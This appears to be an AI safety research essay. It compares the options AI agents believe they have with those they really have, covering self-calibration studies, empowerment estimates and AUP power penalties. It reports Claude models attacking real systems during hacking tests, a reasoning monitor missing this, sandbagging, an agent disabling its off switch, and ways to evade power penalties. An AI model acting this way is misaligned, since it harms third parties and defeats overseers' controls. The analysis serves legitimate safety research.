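To predict which action an agent will choose, we need to know what it believes it can do, but to work out what might happen as a result, we need to know what it can actually do.

### Represented and open options

Take an agent with particular weights, a particular setup and a particular budget. Let A be the set of procedures it could start, and p(o | a) the real chance of an outcome o if it starts procedure a. Let Â be the procedures that its own picture contains, and p̂(o | a) the chance it assigns. The open options are the procedures in A with their real chances, and the represented options are the procedures in Â with the chances the agent assigns. For any one outcome, the best of each is

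open(o) = max over a in A of p(o | a),

rep(o) = max over a in Â of p̂(o | a).

An agent underestimates its power to bring about o if open(o) is larger than rep(o), and overestimates it if rep(o) is larger. Both definitions concern starting a procedure, so both values account for the chance that it fails, as they should for Jane. The agent can still be wrong about its options when the values are equal. For example, it may expect to succeed 90% of the time by a route that is in fact closed, while another route that it has never considered works equally often.

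An agent that doesn't know the safe's six-digit code could still press the right digits, a procedure that is certain to work. To exclude this, p has to be an average over all the codes that fit what the agent has seen, with the agent's actual tools, permissions and budget held fixed. If the agent can try one of the million possible codes each second, it then has a 0.36% chance of opening the safe within an hour. Someone still has to decide which facts count as resources and which as answers, much as someone has to exclude answer keys when measuring an elicitation gap.

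The options an agent represents are harder to determine in practice. A language model may have no stable list of things it can do and may instead infer them each time from the prompt. Researchers can only estimate which options it represents from what it states, plans and chooses.

### Three test cases

The numbers here are invented. Each row gives the agent's best real chance of an outcome and its own estimate.

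| Agent | Outcome | Open | Represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a new code sandbox but no notice of it | Correct total from 10,000 receipts | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Believes that a disabled email tool works | A customer receives a message | 0 | 0.95 |
| Has not yet searched the backups | A lost file is restored | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Before the first agent had the sandbox, it had to add up the receipts in its written reasoning, and its estimated and real chances of success were both 0.05. The sandbox raises the real chance at once because the model could already write the short program required. A model that couldn't program would gain nothing. The agent's estimate stays at 0.05 until it learns about the sandbox from the prompt or comes across it. Even then, it may overlook less obvious uses, such as building its own planning tools, which some agents did in ARC-AGI-3.

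The agent with the disabled email tool is in the position of Jane's twin. Suppose a company runs two copies of it with the same prompt, and the tool works for only one of them. Both copies represent their options in the same way and, apart from randomness, will make the same choice, but only one can email the customer. Companies routinely run identical copies of software, so this case, unlike that of Jane and her twin, need not be hypothetical. If the disabled tool returns an error, a single call will probably correct the agent's belief that it can send email. If the tool always reports "sent", the agent may never find out that it can't.

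The agent with the lost file could search the backups. Suppose it would find the file within its budget 70% of the time, and would then restore it 90% of the time. Its chance of restoring the file is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The agent can start this procedure now, so restoring the file is open to it even though it doesn't yet know how to do it. A smaller budget would lower the actual chance of success without necessarily changing the agent's estimate. If open options included only what the agent already knew how to do, every useful thought would seem to give it new abilities.

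### Models' predictions of their own success

Researchers can partly measure what an agent thinks it can do by asking it how likely it is to succeed at a task and then letting it try. In an early example from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before they proposed one. The models predicted this well, but their probabilities were less accurate on new kinds of task.

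Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, extended this to programming. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and tested separately whether they could. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models overestimated less and were better at telling the tasks apart, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

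Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that estimates its chance of success at p̂ expects to gain 2p̂ − 1 dollars per contract. At p̂ = 0.75 it expects 50 cents, but if its real chance is 0.5, it gains nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and began to make a profit, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Even after failing half the time, every model predicted a success rate above 50%.

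Barkan and colleagues found that the probabilities models stated strongly predicted which contracts they accepted, so the statements probably reflect the estimates that guide the models' decisions and are not just words. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning in the contract and single-task experiments, though, because a model could otherwise solve a short task before giving its estimate.

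More recent models are overconfident on longer tasks too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three models on 100 large software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. At several points in each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. These are the average estimates, in percent:

| Model | Actual success | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After seeing the finished code |
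|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

Before any work began, Gemini's average estimate of the chance of success was 99%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Estimates fell during the work by about as much for attempts that went on to succeed as for those that failed, so the fall is weak evidence that the models became more realistic. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 percentage points, but GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad code.

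These estimates came from an observer with read-only access, so they are a model's predictions about another agent built on the same model. An agent's estimates about its own work may differ. When Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for estimates after every tool call, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. The observer's confidence fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, possibly because they asked it to look for signs of confusion. They also used harder tasks and newer models.

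On the tasks tested, then, models represent too many options as open to them or overrate their chances of success. Such tests can't reveal an option that an agent has never considered, because asking about a task makes the agent consider it. There are signs of underestimation elsewhere, such as METR's agents that wrongly ruled out using the internet. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions to which they clearly knew the answer. This is weaker evidence, because the request is close to self-defeating for a model that also has to supply the answer, and none of the models pointed that out.

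Overconfidence can also affect the scores testers see. Suppose a model wants to hide its ability by scoring exactly 50% on a test. It fails some questions on purpose and expects to get the rest right. If it is overconfident, it will get some of those wrong too and score below 50%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target by enough for testers to notice.

### Teaching an agent to predict its failures

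Training can improve these predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small Qwen model state its confidence c at every step of a task, then rewarded it according to the final result Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)².

Under this rule, an agent scores best by stating its real chance. If that chance is 30%, the agent scores 0.79 on average by stating 0.3, but only 0.43 by stating 0.9.

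In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the average difference between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did no worse at the tasks. Hathidara also measured the probability that a step from a successful attempt gets a higher confidence rating than a step from a failed one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. In a shopping environment, training on recorded attempts raised this probability from 0.46 to 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.80 there and did at least as well as the trained agent in the other two environments, so some of these results are less impressive than they look.

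Most of the real improvement came from recognising at the first step which tasks the agent would fail. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task was harder. The first skill is more useful to an agent for representing its options. But the agent learned it from results in one setup, and a new tool could immediately make its estimates too low. None of these experiments gave an agent a new tool and then checked whether its predictions adjusted.

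### Agents told that they had no internet access

In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The prompts described a fictional exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

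The prompt contained the same error the testers had made. Testers' errors about an agent's options are logically separate from the agent's own, but the two can share a cause, because testers often write the description the agent relies on. If Mythos 5 accepted the prompt's description, its actions had effects far beyond those it represented, because it would have assigned almost no chance to harming a real company when the chance was high.

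Anthropic had explained the incidents in roughly this way in July, but it withdrew that explanation in September, saying that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from their written reasoning alone. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite a lot of evidence against this. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time. Anthropic also reran the attempt from several points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. At times it had noted that its next step would work whether or not the system was real.

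So Mythos 5 may have partly represented the real effects but given them little weight. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity is weak evidence that the model was less sure than its statements suggested.

The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its error. This looks more like a misunderstanding of what its actions would do, although the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It understood what it could do but misjudged whether it was permitted to do it, and hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely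 to proceed.

Anthropic's tests before release had not included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and could not be solved within its limits. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet. A monitoring program that read the models' reasoning also missed the original incident, because claims about a simulation in that reasoning led the program to treat the model's actions as having no real consequences.

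### Measuring the influence an agent exercises

Another approach ignores what an agent states and measures how much its actions affect what happens later. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a quantity called effective empowerment. Let s be the current state of the environment, a the agent's action and s′ a later state. Then

E = average over s, a and s′ of log₂ [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)].

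The fraction divides the probability of the later state given the agent's action by its probability when we know only the current state and how the agent usually behaves there. If knowing the action makes the later state easier to predict, the agent has influence. The number of steps between the two states is random and equals k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. A larger γ makes longer delays more likely, and at γ = 0.9 the average delay is nine steps.

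An agent faces two unlocked doors that lead to different rooms, with no way back. If it picks each door half the time, the room it enters has a probability of 1/2 before we know its choice and 1 afterwards, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If both doors are locked, its empowerment is zero. If both are unlocked but the agent picks the left one 90% of the time, its choice gives an average of about 0.47 bits of information about the room. If it always picks the left door, that average is zero, even though the right door is unlocked.

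Older definitions of empowerment use the maximum over all ways of choosing, which is 1 bit whenever both doors are unlocked. Song and colleagues could calculate that maximum for simple games. As the games became more complicated, agents' effective empowerment fell further below this maximum.

For ordinary transcripts, nobody knows the probabilities in the formula. Estimating them by counting doesn't work well, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. Song and colleagues instead convert each observation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a network to pick the observation that actually came later from a group that includes observations from other transcripts. The network does this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well. The difference between the two scores approximates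 the logarithm in the formula, and averaging it over many transcripts gives the estimate. In two small games where the researchers could also calculate the answer directly, the estimated and calculated rankings of states agreed closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

The estimates changed with the setup as well as the model. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Showing the agent its three previous steps raised the Tower of Hanoi figure from about 0.3 to 0.4. Stronger commercial models generally scored higher than weaker ones. Among the open models, larger versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher, but larger versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 did not.

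On a set of test websites, Song and colleagues hid the password for a shop's administration pages on another page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 tasks when it had one step of memory, but failed without it. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.09. True values can't be negative, so the −0.09 reflects approximation error. The method identified logging in as an important step without anyone labelling it, which could help people monitor agents that gain access to restricted systems.

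An agent can have more influence over its environment without doing better at its tasks. On tasks that required reasoning about prices, higher empowerment did not bring better results. In another part of the test, a Qwen model left the copied websites for real ones in 40% of its attempts, which raised its empowerment score even as it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test where the models passed only 3–7% of tasks, smaller models invented tool calls, and the variety of error messages that resulted looked like influence.

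The formula does not include the agent's expectations. A program that chose doors at random and predicted nothing would score 1 bit, and an agent's confidence in a disabled tool would not raise its score. The measure also leaves out actions that the agent never takes, so an unused sandbox adds nothing. The transcripts come from one setup, so adding a tool or lengthening the memory requires new ones. If the estimate is sound, a high score is good evidence of real influence in that setup, but a low score may come from an agent that always takes the left door.

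## Power penalties computed from the agent's own estimates

An agent's errors about its own options become a safety problem if designers use its estimates to stop it from gaining power. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the agent's estimates in this way. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed it as protection against badly specified rewards. Suppose designers reward a factory robot for making widgets and forget to penalise it for breaking equipment. Correcting the reward later won't repair the equipment the robot has already broken.

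AUP gives the robot auxiliary goals besides its task and deducts reward for actions that change how well it could pursue them. The auxiliary goals can be random. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designers meant to specify.

Turner had described an early version in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and later added that power-seeking seemed the worst part of goal-directed behaviour. On this view, an agent with a badly chosen goal harms people mainly because doing so makes it more able to achieve that goal. A penalty that removes the benefit of gaining power would therefore also remove most of the reason for harm.

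### The formula

For a state s, let ∅ be the action of doing nothing, and let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value of taking action a and then pursuing auxiliary goal i as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes across the goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In the 2019 experiments, scale(s) was Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total value of doing nothing. The penalty therefore measures change in proportion to what the agent could already achieve. A designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

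The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids an imminent shutdown becomes more able to pursue nearly every goal, so the formula penalises that action. In one of the five small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used for testing, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off switch.

The agent also compares each action with doing nothing from its current position, rather than with a world in which it never acted. Suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. In a world where the agent never acted, the vase breaks, so under that comparison an intact vase keeps incurring a penalty. The agent then has an incentive to collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Comparing step by step removes this incentive.

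But a comparison over a single step can miss most of a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 per step, and each step counts 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250. An agent with two steps to disable its off switch can get 250 by disabling it now, or 249 by doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, although doing so prevents a shutdown that would have reduced this value by 250. To address this, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a model of the world and had it simulate several steps of inaction after each choice. That version passed all five tests, while the version without a model disabled the switch.

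*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the simulated agent does nothing after its first action, so it can jump but cannot prepare to land. The paper suggests simulating what the agent would really do next. It also notes that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for some jobs, such as driving on a motorway.

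### Where the estimates come from

The Q-values in the formula are the best results the agent could achieve, but the agent has to estimate them from experience. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates, the penalty and the resulting values all converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps learning. The proof assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, an agent that never stops exploring, a learning rate that shrinks on a standard schedule, and a scaling term that stays positive and converges. A new tool changes which actions exist or what they lead to, so estimates that had converged in the old environment may be wrong in the new one. The proof gives no limit on how long they would take to recover.

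*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied AUP to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die and an agent can easily destroy them. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers built a single auxiliary goal from what it observed. They trained a network for a million steps to estimate how well the agent could pursue that goal. They then froze the network, so that its estimates no longer changed, and trained the agent on its real task, with the penalty, for another 3.9 million steps.

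The method worked well on some tasks. In levels where new cells appeared at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On another task, it earned less reward than the ordinary agent, with 63% of the side effects. More complicated auxiliary goals were harder to learn and tended to go with more side effects, presumably because the network estimated their values badly. If so, errors in the estimates weaken the protection against side effects. However, the experiments measured damage to cell patterns, not the agent's power.

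The 2019 paper had suggested reusing estimates even more widely. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and deploy it with a more ambitious task and the values it had learned for the earlier ones. The penalty would make the agent careful with vases and equipment, but it would also depend on what the agent had been able to do with them during training.

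### Why the agent's own beliefs looked like an advantage

Other proposals penalise an agent for changing the world, so they need a good description of it. If the description is very detailed, almost any action changes it greatly, because small disturbances grow in a chaotic environment. Lindner and colleagues expect this to most affect agents that predict precisely, which would foresee large effects from every action and so do nothing. Making such an agent worse at predicting would be a bad solution, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

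AUP measures only the agent's own abilities. If the agent rearranged some stars that nobody could ever reach, the physical change would be enormous, but the agent could still achieve about as much as before. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, listed this as an attraction of AUP in the Alignment Newsletter. The agent could reason about its own beliefs without tracing every effect on the outside world, and the designers would not have to specify human values.

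Shah was summarising a conceptual version that penalises changes in power in the everyday sense, and doubted that the published formula would do the same. In Turner's account, an event has an impact on an agent only if it changes what the agent believes it can achieve. If an agent with perfect foresight in a world without chance is going to control a factory by Friday, it already knows this on Monday, so taking the factory changes none of its beliefs and has no impact. One could say that the agent had that power all along. Turner agreed, added that the same holds on average in a world with chance, and became more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of gaining power.

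The formula avoids that result in two ways. First, it uses auxiliary goals, which the agent is not trying to achieve, so even an agent with perfect foresight can make them easier or harder to reach. Shah considered this a good stand-in for power except in very strange situations or against an agent that searches for loopholes. Second, the formula compares acting with doing nothing. Shah thought this comparison made poor use of the agent's understanding of the world and that its effect would depend heavily on the environment. Shah also expected a strong trade-off between ruling out catastrophes and keeping the agent useful.

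An agent could evade the penalty. If its auxiliary goal is survival, it could build a machine that detects any attempt to pursue survival and keeps the agent's chance of surviving at its original level. The agent could then gain a great deal of power without changing the value the formula measures. Turner proposed using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, so that it could not become better at the task without a penalty. Critics answered that the agent could build a second agent to do the task and restrain the first, so that acting and doing nothing always looked equally good. Turner acknowledges in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) having no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

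These loopholes exist even if the agent's beliefs are correct. Outdated beliefs cause a simpler problem, because the method is meant to penalise only the power an agent expects to gain. Turner explained this in reply to a reader who asked about unexpected gains.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an agent looks after a company's servers. Its one auxiliary goal is to get a message to every customer, and the value of that goal is the agent's chance of achieving it. Doing nothing leaves this chance at 0.30. The agent can earn a task reward of 0.10 by applying a configuration file. λ is 1, and the scaling term is the value of doing nothing.

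The file would also give the agent a better scaffold, with a command line and a lasting memory. The agent learned its estimates without either, so it expects its chance to be 0.32 after applying the file. The penalty is

|0.32 − 0.30| / 0.30 ≈ 0.067.

This is less than 0.10, so the agent applies the file. If its chance with the new scaffold is really 0.90, the penalty should have been

|0.90 − 0.30| / 0.30 = 2.0,

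and the agent should have left the file alone.

Now suppose the operators install the scaffold themselves before the agent chooses, and the agent estimates its new abilities correctly. Doing nothing is now worth 0.90 and applying the file is worth 0.92. The correct penalty is 0.02/0.90 ≈ 0.022, so the agent applies the file. The agent's chance of reaching every customer has tripled, but AUP does not penalise this because the operators caused it. AUP never penalises power that people grant from outside, however accurate the agent's estimates are. The scaling term, which is the value of doing nothing, has also tripled, so the same 0.02 gain from applying the file incurs a third of the earlier penalty.

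An overconfident agent can make the opposite mistake and refuse a harmless action because it expects to gain a lot of power from it. But overconfidence can also make the penalty too low. If the agent wrongly believes that it could already reach nearly every customer, it will underestimate a real gain. The table compares these cases, again with a task reward of 0.10.

| Case | Estimated value: do nothing, act | Computed penalty | True value: do nothing, act | Correct penalty | What the agent does |
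|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not foresee the new scaffold's effect | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.067 | 0.30, 0.90 | 2.0 | Acts, wrongly |
| Operators installed the scaffold first | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.022 | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.022 | Acts, rightly |
| Overrates what acting would add | 0.30, 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.067 | Refrains, wrongly |
| Overrates what it can already do | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.022 | 0.30, 0.90 | 2.0 | Acts, wrongly |

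For an action that raises the value of a single auxiliary goal, with λ = 1, the penalty simplifies to

Q(s, a)/Q(s, ∅) − 1.

The penalty is too low whenever the agent underestimates the ratio of the two values. The agent may be badly wrong about both values and still compute the right penalty if it gets their ratio right.

### From later enhancements to unpenalised power

If AUP were applied to agents whose scaffolds and tools improve after release, one could argue as follows:

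1. The penalty depends on the agent's estimates of what it could achieve.
2. Those estimates reflect the setups in which the agent learned them.
3. People later run the same agent with better scaffolds, more tools and larger budgets, which widen its options.
4. The agent's estimates lag behind the change.
5. Some of its gains in power therefore go unpenalised.

The conclusion holds only if the new setup also raises the value of some action by a larger factor than it raises the value of doing nothing. Suppose the operators give the server agent a command line, which raises its chance of reaching every customer from 0.30 to 0.60 if it does nothing. Taking an administrator's password would have raised that chance only to 0.32 before, but with the command line it would raise it to 0.90. The correct penalty for taking the password is now (0.90 − 0.60)/0.60 = 0.5. An agent that still relies on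 its old estimates computes (0.32 − 0.30)/0.30 ≈ 0.067, so it takes the password for a task reward of 0.10.

If the command line had doubled both of the old values, to 0.60 and 0.64, the penalty would still have been 0.067, and the agent's outdated estimates would have done no harm. If it had added 0.30 to both, the correct penalty would have been 0.033, and the agent would have been too cautious. Such cases are the strongest objection to the argument, because a general improvement may help an agent about equally whether or not it takes a particular action. The argument works best for resources that become useful only with better tools, such as passwords, money or access to more computers. A stronger scaffold plausibly makes these more valuable, but nobody has measured how often it raises the value of acting more than the value of doing nothing.

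The first two premises depend on how designers build the agent. The formula does not require frozen estimates, and the values could come from another system. In SafeLife, however, the estimates came from an earlier stage of training. Some agents also compute no penalty in deployment. The SafeLife agent received the penalty as part of its reward during training, and afterwards kept only the habits it had learned. If someone gave it a new tool, it would not compute a penalty that took the tool into account, even if a perfect estimate were available.

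An agent that continues to learn in deployment might catch up. How soon depends on how easily it can discover what it is missing. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, studied agents that don't know all their possible actions but can spend time looking for new ones. Let D(t) be the chance that the t-th search finds a missing action after all the earlier searches have failed. If D(t) is always below 1 and the sum of D(t) over all searches is finite, no algorithm can guarantee nearly the best possible performance. For example, if D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², the chance that t searches have all failed is

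(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which never falls to one half. If the sum is infinite, the agent can eventually learn to do well. At a constant 1% per search, the chance that it has still found nothing after 500 searches is about 0.7%.

A tool listed in the prompt is easy to discover, but a new way of combining old tools may be more like a mathematical proof. Halpern and colleagues give proofs as an example of something that seems less likely to turn up the longer one looks. Their agents know they may have missed something, whereas an agent that doesn't suspect this has no reason to search. An agent may also find out that an action makes it powerful only by taking it, which is too late for a penalty to deter it. An agent trained to avoid large changes will probably try fewer new actions and so learn more slowly.

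Capable agents may not need that experience. A language model can probably infer much of what a new command line would let it do by reading the description, and might revise its estimates before acting. Studies of how well models predict their own success have mostly found overconfidence, which is not the error that the fourth premise describes. But designers can't assume that a penalty improves along with the agent's reasoning. If a separate network supplies the values, as in SafeLife, the agent might use a new tool expertly while the network still outputs its old values. Side effects there tended to increase as Turner and colleagues trained agents on more varied levels, although AUP agents still caused fewer than ordinary ones.

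The effects of new scaffolds may also be too small to matter, since the clearest general gains have mostly been below 10 points. In the example, the agent expects the file to raise its chance by 0.02 and should refrain if the rise is more than 0.03, so an underestimate of just over 0.01 would change the decision. But the mistake would not be very serious, because the agent would gain very little power. Small errors matter more if they accumulate. Ten unnoticed rises of 10% each would multiply the agent's chance by about 2.6, from 0.30 to 0.78. Large effects such as those on ARC-AGI-3 could produce a serious error in one step, but only if the agent failed to anticipate them and they made some action much more valuable than doing nothing.

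### The missing evidence about language models

The evidence from language models directly supports only the third premise, because a higher score doesn't show what the model expected. Applying this evidence to power penalties means inferring from one kind of system to another. The AUP experiments used small reinforcement-learning agents in games, with a fixed list of actions and a numerical value for each. A language model may have no such stable values for an arbitrary goal.

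No one appears to have published a case of training a language model with an AUP penalty. The closest work, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), used other models to score a language model's possible actions and penalised those whose scores differed most from a safe default. It applied the penalty when the model chose an action, not during training. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to a power penalty, training agents to increase people's power.

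Researchers could test the argument without a language model. They could train a SafeLife agent with the penalty, give it a new action that makes some resource much more useful, and see whether it starts to collect that resource. If it did, they could repeat the test with updated estimates to see whether the old estimates caused the behavior.

### Remedies and their costs

Designers could also get estimates from an outside model, which might account for a scaffold the agent has never used, and apply whichever penalty was higher. A gain would then go unpenalised only if both estimates missed it. But outside estimates can contain the same mistake as the agent's, especially if they come from whoever wrote the agent's tool descriptions. They also require judging what the agent could do in the world, which is the difficulty that relying on its own beliefs was supposed to avoid. A measure taken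 from transcripts, such as the effective empowerment that Song and colleagues estimate, leaves out options the agent has never used, which are also the ones its own estimates are most likely to miss.

Another remedy is to assume the worst case within some margin of error. If the server agent's estimates could each be wrong by 0.05, a cautious designer would use 0.37 for acting and 0.25 for doing nothing, which gives a penalty of 0.12/0.25 = 0.48. The agent would then leave the file alone, as it should if the file leads to the better scaffold. But it would also refuse a file that truly raised its chance by only 0.02, along with most other useful work. The margin is also far smaller than the true gain of 0.60, so if the task reward were 1 instead of 0.10, the agent would still act when it shouldn't.

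Raising λ has a similar drawback. When Turner and colleagues raised it far enough in SafeLife, the agent stopped moving. Designers might start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe. A value chosen with one scaffold may also be wrong for the next.

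Designers could instead re-estimate the values after every change to the setup. Turner and colleagues did something similar for the SafeLife levels with randomly appearing cells. They started training on easier levels without such cells, and trained the network that estimates the auxiliary value on both kinds of level. Re-estimating deals with the lag most directly, but it takes time. In the standard SafeLife runs, building the auxiliary goal and learning its value took 1.1 million of the 5 million steps. An agent with many tools would also have to practise pursuing its auxiliary goals with each new tool, preferably somewhere it could do no harm, and the results might not carry over to the real world. The designers would also need to know about every change, including a customer's new scaffold or a fall in token prices that lets the agent work for longer.

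Keeping the agent's prompt, tools and budget the same as when it learned its estimates would avoid most of this work. But its owners would give up the benefits of later improvements, which are very large on some tasks. They also could not enforce the restriction on anyone who had downloaded the weights. The agent's options could still change as other people built new websites and services that its old tools could reach. The agent might also write new tools for itself, as some agents did in ARC-AGI-3.

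Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to ask a person for advice. That would help an overconfident agent that was about to refuse a harmless action, but not the server agent that underestimated its gain, because its penalty was low. Requiring the agent to ask whenever its tools or permissions changed would catch more of these cases but cause frequent interruptions.

None of these remedies would penalise power that the operators grant. Even with perfect estimates, the server agent in the example went from a chance of 0.30 to 0.90 without a penalty. To limit such increases, the operators would have to retest the agent with the new scaffold before giving it access, and be willing to withhold the scaffold if it made the agent too powerful.
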